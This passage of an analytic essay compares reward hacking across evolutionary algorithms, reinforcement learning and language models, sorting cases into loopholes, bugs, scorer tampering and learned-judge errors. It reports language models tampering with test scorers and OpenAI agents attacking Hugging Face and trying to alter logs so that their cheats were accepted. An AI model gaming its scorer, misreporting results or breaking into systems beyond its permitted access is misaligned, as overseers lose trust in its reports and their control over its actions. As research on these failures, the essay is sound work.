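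Their training experiments are more relevant to the argument. They trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on several of these gridworlds. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding behaviour at once, and settled on it before discovering the safer one.

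None of these studies ran an evolutionary algorithm on the boat race or gave all three families the same misspecified task. A proper comparison would give each family the same board, score and number of steps, repeat the search from many starting points, and report how often each family's searches ended in the loop. It could also vary the reward so that the loop scored slightly less than a lap, to find out how much of an advantage the intended behaviour needs.

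### The weakest premise

The boat race shows a conflict between the fourth and fifth premises. An agent that picks moves blindly can find the loop thousands of times more easily than the lap, but a model that can interpret the arrows may find the lap more easily. How easy a solution is to reach therefore depends on the optimizer, so we cannot assume in an argument about all optimizers that the same solution is easy for each of them.

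Even within one family of optimizers, how easily a solution is found depends on how the programmer encodes the candidates. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots that drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer with small corrections, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning in eccentric loops. According to Lehman and colleagues, settings that produce spinning fill a very large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needs delicately balanced settings. Spinning was not a loophole, since it also worked better in some respects, but it could have been rare under a different encoding.

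Lehman and colleagues, judging from long experience, write that exploiting a loophole is "often functionally simpler" for evolution than doing the task. Krčah's toppling poles and GenProg's deletions fit this claim. NetHack's hallucinated Oracle fits it less well, because the agent had to survive thousands of turns before it could eat the right monster.

I think this makes the fourth premise the weakest, but the argument doesn't always need it. When the loophole scores higher than anything else, as the lagoon did in CoastRunners, a thorough enough search should find it even if it is hard to reach. How easy the loophole is to reach matters when the scores tie, as in the boat race, or when the search stops at the first good solution it finds. In those cases the argument shows only that a new optimizer could exploit the loophole, not that it will, since that depends on how the optimizer works.

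### Two robots that stopped using their feet

Dharna and colleagues support the argument with similar exploits from different families of optimizers. Their main example pairs the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips.

Antoine Cully's team found the elbow walk with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. The team sorted gaits by foot contact. Sumeet Batra and colleagues later sorted gaits the same way, using a method that combines reinforcement learning with this kind of search, called quality-diversity search.

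The humanoid task normally ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. When Batra and colleagues removed that rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air while its feet hardly touched the ground.

The resemblance is striking, but the two experiments shared more than a score. Both searches set aside a place for gaits with almost no foot contact and tried to fill it, so in a sense both teams had asked for a robot that moves without its feet. Batra's method also collects solutions in a way borrowed from evolutionary search, which makes it a poor example of ordinary reinforcement learning. The robots' bodies and the task rules differed, so nobody can tell how much the change of optimizer mattered. It is also doubtful that either gait defeated its designers' purpose, since both teams were looking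 for unusual ways to move.

Another of their pairs compares evolution with reinforcement learning more clearly. Karl Sims's evolved creatures grew tall and fell over to gain speed, and in 2019 David Ha reported that reinforcement learning in a two-dimensional simulator produced closely related tricks with body shape. Here too, the two cases used different simulators as well as different optimizers.

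Dharna and colleagues conclude from such cases that reward hacking "is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". The cases support that conclusion, because a few clear examples are enough to show that reward hacking is not limited to evolution. They do not show that every optimizer will do it, or that all families of optimizers do it equally often.

### What collections of stories leave out

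Much of the evidence that such loopholes recur is anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions that researchers sent in after a call on digital-evolution mailing lists, and they describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, of which 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources.

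Neither collection can give a rate, because nobody knows how many experiments the stories came from. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 projects, about 9 per cent of projects produced a story, but if they came from 100,000, the share was 0.09 per cent. Some stories also describe welcome surprises, such as Bentley's tables.

Selecting anecdotes for surprise probably makes loopholes look more common than they are. When an optimizer does the job properly despite an available loophole, there is no story to send in, and usually nobody learns that the loophole existed. Publication practices create the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that scientific papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so failed objectives go unreported. A loophole that a researcher spots and fixes in an afternoon is unlikely to reach a journal or a collection. It is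 hard to say which bias is larger.

The two collections are also not independent, because they share leading authors and the second retells several of the older cases. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their own experiments surprise them. That would be an improvement, but it would still miss loopholes that researchers expected.

Studies with a known number of attempts are much better evidence. Qi and colleagues, for instance, checked all 414 of GenProg's patches, and SpecBench measured about 2,000 runs by coding agents. But each study covers only one or two kinds of optimizer and defines failure in its own way, so their figures cannot be used to rank the families of optimizers.

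### Whether people are the common cause

A critic could accept all these cases and still blame the people who wrote the objectives rather than optimization itself. Evolution, reinforcement learning and language models have little in common as methods, but people specified the task for each of them, and people everywhere leave out what seems obvious.

Much of this argument is true. Leike and colleagues themselves say that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. But an incomplete score causes no failure until something searches for ways to raise it. People who play CoastRunners see the same score as the agent did, and they generally race. The failure requires both the omission and the search, so removing either one would prevent it.

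A search can also find opportunistic solutions when nobody has specified a goal. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs with no fitness function. Some programs lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. These parasites weren't exploiting a loophole, because there was no intended goal for them to miss. This sort of opportunism can arise without any omission by the designer, though the omission is what makes it a failure.

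The objection weakens the evidence in one respect. Researchers borrow benchmarks and scoring rules from other fields, so similar exploits in two families may partly reflect the same copied mistake.

### Optimizers that may escape

A system that only imitates people is one likely exception. It is trained to match their demonstrations, not to raise the task's score, so it has no incentive to exploit that score. It may copy a loophole that a demonstrator used, but it won't look for new ones. OpenAI's Minecraft model is consistent with this, since it learned to collect phantom crafting tables when reinforcement learning began to reward it for items.

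Pure imitation is only a narrow exception. CycleGAN was also trained to imitate, since its maps had to resemble real ones, but adding one more requirement was enough to create a loophole. Pure imitation also gives up the main attraction of optimization, which is that it can find better solutions than people have. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, rediscovered corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones. Training it purely to imitate human play would not have rewarded that change. Developers who want results like that will go on optimizing scores.

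An agent could also treat its stated reward as evidence about the reward the designer intended, and act cautiously when that evidence is ambiguous. Leike and colleagues describe such a method, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, which had given promising results on toy problems.

In the boat race, laps are as good as the loop if the designer wanted the boat to enter arrow tiles, and better if she wanted it to go round the track. An agent that gives the second possibility any weight should therefore choose laps.

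CoastRunners is a harder case because the exploit scores higher than racing. Suppose that racing is worth 1 whatever the designer wanted, while circling is worth 1.2 if she wanted points and 0 if she wanted a finished race. Circling is then the better choice only if the agent is more than 83 per cent sure that she wanted points. To make this calculation, the agent must also recognize that finishing the race might be the goal.

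Neither kind of system refutes the argument, because neither is guided by the task's score alone. They do show that its conclusion should not cover every machine that learns. A language model that knows what the user wants is only a partial exception, because further training on the score can teach it to act against the user's wishes anyway.

### Whether designers are getting better

The first premise could also become less true as researchers learn from their mistakes. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, but still get comical results when they first try a new simulation. Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers expect a reward function to have loopholes, and they advise against trusting a new one even after extensive testing. Neither collection measures whether loopholes have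 become rarer.

Some of what researchers have learned is built into the benchmarks. Designers of walking tasks added the minimum torso height mainly to save computing time and stabilize training, but it also ruled out sliding along on the hips. The rule protected people who used the standard task from that gait, whether or not they knew about it, until Batra and colleagues removed it. A new task lacks such accumulated rules, which may be why loopholes in new tasks still surprise experienced researchers.

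## Whether rival mechanisms recur as widely

Bugs, tampering and fooled judges have also appeared in more than one family of optimizers. Loopholes might still recur most widely, but showing this requires comparing them with these rival mechanisms.

The most common failure today, or the most harmful, need not be the one most likely to appear in an optimizer that nobody has built yet. Four criteria bear on that last question:

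1. The failure has appeared in all three families.
2. It does not need a particular implementation, such as a certain coding error, file permission or type of judge.
3. It survives repair, so that fixing the known cases does not end it.
4. Researchers have measured how often it happens, as well as telling stories about it.

### Bugs in simulators and games

Karl Sims, whose land creatures fell over to gain speed, also evolved swimming creatures. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked for ordinary movement, but the errors could add up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, gained energy from the errors, and swam unrealistically fast.

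A frictionless spring shows how quickly such errors can grow. Its energy should stay constant, but at each step Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω (omega) measures how fast the spring oscillates. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10 per cent over 1,000 steps. If the spring oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold. Water resistance would have absorbed some of the gain in Sims's simulator, but fast twitching would still have gained far more than slow strokes.

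Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search reduced the robots to a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact, and the force that corrected this pushed the robots upwards. The robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor.

Feldt's aircraft brake got its perfect scores from a force calculation that overflowed to zero. Reinforcement learning agents have exploited bugs too, as when the hide-and-seek players pushed a ramp through a solid wall. Of the 414 GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues re-examined, 167 passed because of errors in the testing software.

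Fixing a bug usually ends the exploit that depended on it. After Sims patched his simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But a researcher who fixes one bug still doesn't know how many remain, and William Punch's carbon model had a second fault hidden behind the first. Lehman and colleagues write that Feldt's experience led to theories about using evolution to test software. Searching for bugs this way makes sense only if evolution is good at finding them.

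### Tampering with the scorer

The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers is a clear case of tampering in evolution. Among reinforcement learning agents that play games or control robots, the nearest case is ambiguous. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method by Michael Dennis and colleagues that trains a generator of practice tasks together with two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The generator's reward is the difference between the two agents' scores, so it should produce tasks that one agent can do and the other cannot yet.

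In a robotics experiment, the generator could change the forces on the robot while either of two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, was controlling it. Its reward was the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and it appeared to tell the agents apart and make the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. For example, if the antagonist scored 60 and the protagonist 50 under equal treatment, the generator would earn 10, but if unequal treatment changed the scores to 90 and 10, it would earn 80.

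This case resembles a loophole because the program subtracted the scores correctly, but the objective did not require both agents to face the same task. It also resembles tampering because the generator distorted the antagonist's score, which is used to judge the protagonist's. The researchers did not fully establish how the generator distinguished the agents, so the case is weak evidence for either label.

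Most of the evidence of tampering comes from language models. Tampering accounted for 19 per cent of exploits in Thaman's benchmark. It was one of the two most common kinds of exploit for four of the five models with the highest exploit rates, and for none of the other eight. One model considered changing the number of iterations in a speed test to improve the reported result, and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

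The most serious incident of 2026 also involved a scorer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

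Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) were involved. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent several days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, sometimes attempting to tamper with logs.

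Altering logs to get a cheat accepted would be tampering, but breaking into another company's computers to learn about a scorer is not in itself. The agents' aims are also hard to establish. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company's summary of the findings, states that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Until that is known, the attack is good evidence that capable agents may target a scorer, but not that training for high scores taught them to.

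Tampering meets the second criterion poorly because it requires access to the scoring process. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting access to files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 4.1 per cent, and protecting the grader more strictly reduced it to 3.8 per cent. These averages cover every kind of exploit, so the effect on tampering alone may have been larger or smaller. The July attack shows a limit of such restrictions, since agents that can break through a barrier may regain access that designers thought they had removed.

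### Errors by learned judges

Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT language model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Dharna and colleagues recount that the language model steered every story towards a wedding party. The transition was usually smooth, but at least once the model ended its current story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The published tests used only prompts from a collection of fiction.

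Christiano suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and probably classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. If so, a wedding would score highest however the story began.

This is only partly the judge's error. Weddings are happy occasions, so an accurate judge of sentiment would also score them highly. The objective also had a loophole, because it did not require the story to stay on its subject. With a better judge, the model might still have added irrelevant happy events, such as birthdays and family reunions.

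ACES, the puzzle generator whose false comments misled its judge, is a cleaner example. It sorts puzzles by the programming skills they need. If each of ten skills is either needed or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories. In an experiment that began with three puzzles, the judge copied the skills from the comments, and most of the categories filled up. A judge that correctly identified the skills would have rejected the false labels.

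Rainbow Teaming used the evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A prompt's fitness was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the mutated prompts that fooled the classifier were very unlike its training data.

Even rare classifier errors can matter in such a search. Suppose that out of every 1,000 prompts, one gets an unsafe answer and two get safe answers that the classifier labels unsafe. If all three score equally well, two thirds of the prompts the search keeps are useless, and it breeds new prompts from them. Samvelyan's team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit.

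An evolutionary algorithm also trained the controller that stopped monsters from shooting in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation of Doom. The controller could read the internal state of the neural network that ran the simulation, which made the network's mistakes easier to exploit. The network simulated the game rather than scoring behavior, but it too was wrong because the search had moved away from the network's training data.

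Optimizing against a learned judge does not always go wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures and used deep neural networks to judge how interesting they were. People could recognize what many of the pictures showed. A selection of them won an award at a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where 21.3 per cent of submissions won one.

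The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a recurring pattern in which training appears to go well, but the gains come from parts of the reward model that do not correspond to real use. It illustrates this pattern with a sketch, not a measured rate. Cheng and colleagues provide firmer evidence, since they saw such errors in every experiment that used only process rewards.

Learned-evaluator error is more likely than most bugs to persist after a fix. Samvelyan's team found a better judge, but nobody can check a learned judge on every possible prompt. The error arises only when a learned judge, or a person in that role, does the scoring, so an optimizer scored by a stopwatch would not have this problem. Replacing a simple formula with a learned judge may therefore remove loopholes but introduce errors.

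### The mechanisms compared by family

The table gives one documented case for each combination of mechanism and family, where one exists.

| Mechanism | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | Poles that toppled instead of jumping | A boat that circled a lagoon instead of racing | A "compiler" that looked up stored outputs |
| Bug exploitation | Brake software that made a force overflow to zero | Hide-and-seek players that pushed a ramp through a wall | FunSearch programs that returned complex numbers to code expecting decimals |
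| Scorer tampering | A program that deleted the correct answers | None found | A model that made a test program stop early and report success |
| Learned-evaluator error | Prompts that made safe answers look unsafe | A hand that only appeared to grasp an object | Stories that turned into wedding parties |

Loopholes, bugs and learned-evaluator errors have all appeared in every family, so the first criterion does little to distinguish these mechanisms. The empty cell probably reflects the agents' limited actions, since an agent that can only steer a boat or move a robot's joints cannot edit the program that scores it. Language models trained by reinforcement learning do tamper with their scoring, but those cases belong in the last column.

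Some of the cells are not fully independent. In FunSearch, a language model wrote the programs and an evolutionary algorithm selected them, so the bug could count under either language models or evolution.

### What remains when the scorer works perfectly

The best argument for loopholes comes from the second and third criteria. Removing every bug, putting the scorer where no candidate can reach it, and using no learned judge would rule out all three rival mechanisms, but a test that checks only whether a list is in order would still accept an empty list.

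The GenProg patches give some idea of the size of this effect. Correcting the testing software would have removed the reason 167 wrong patches passed. Another 242 wrong patches would still have passed, and none of them needed access to the scorer.

Experiments on real hardware also avoid simulator bugs. Adrian Thompson used evolution to connect the elements of a reconfigurable chip into a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. Lehman and colleagues report that after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson disabled elements that seemed to be disconnected, it performed worse. The score didn't test whether the circuit would work on other chips, an omission for anyone who wanted that. But Thompson wanted to see what evolution would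 do with a real chip, so calling this a loophole would assume a goal he may not have had.

Loopholes remain even when the software is perfect, but a critic can reply that the same is true of bugs when the objective is perfect. If Feldt had written a complete objective for his aircraft brake, for example, the force would still have overflowed to zero.

In principle, bugs are easier to fix than omissions in the objective. A programmer can compare the simulated force with the force that physics predicts, but nobody has a complete written version of the intended goal to compare with the objective. In practice the difference is smaller, because hardly anyone verifies a whole simulator or game. New software also brings new bugs, so designers may never run out of either bugs or omissions. I think loopholes have an advantage on these two criteria, but the examples here cannot show that it is large.

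### How the labels affect the ranking

Many recorded exploits by language models involve tampering, which counts against the claim that loopholes recur more widely than other mechanisms. Only one of the seven exploits from AlphaEvolve and similar systems was a clear loophole. In the training data for Qwen-Turbo, however, loopholes were more common, with special-casing in 30 per cent of runs and tampering in at most 12 per cent. Investigated incidents also give a distorted picture, because an attack on another company gets a public report, while a function that fails on an untested input may never be noticed.

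Some cases fit more than one label. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin held a competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved neural network that won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

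The move was legal, and the competition correctly counted the crash as a loss, so this could be a loophole in a score that measured wins rather than skilful play. But the trick worked only because the opposing programs could not handle a legal move, so it could equally be bug exploitation. The classification depends on whether those programs count as components that have to work properly.

Sims's swimmers raise a similar problem. If his code implemented Euler's method correctly, the simulator worked as programmed but still violated the laws of physics.

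The labels can even reverse a ranking based on measured rates. There were 409 incorrect GenProg patches, and their causes can be divided in at least three ways:

| How to label the causes | Loopholes | Bugs or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Count every fault in the testing software as part of a bad specification | 409 | 0 |
| Count only tests that worked as written | 242 | 167 |
| Also treat a test that ignores the program's output as broken | 105 | 304 |

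The first row follows the broad definition by Krakovna and colleagues, which treats a faulty environment as part of a misspecified task, so loopholes necessarily outnumber bugs. The second row uses the documentation test. The third is also defensible, because a programmer might reasonably call a test broken if it never checks the answer. The data therefore support the claim that loopholes are more common than bugs only under the first two definitions.

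### Evolution's most common surprise

Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". Many of the co-authors have run such experiments for decades, so their opinion deserves some weight. But it rests on that experience and the anecdotes researchers sent in, not on a count of how often each kind of surprise occurs.

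Surprises of this kind are not clearly the most common in their own collection. It has five headed entries on misspecified fitness functions and six on bugs, although some entries contain several cases. The first group also includes the deleted answer files and the faulty carbon model, which are not clearly loopholes. They chose the anecdotes partly for interest, so these counts measure frequency no better than their general impression does. The survey they propose could test that impression if it also recorded the cause of each surprise.
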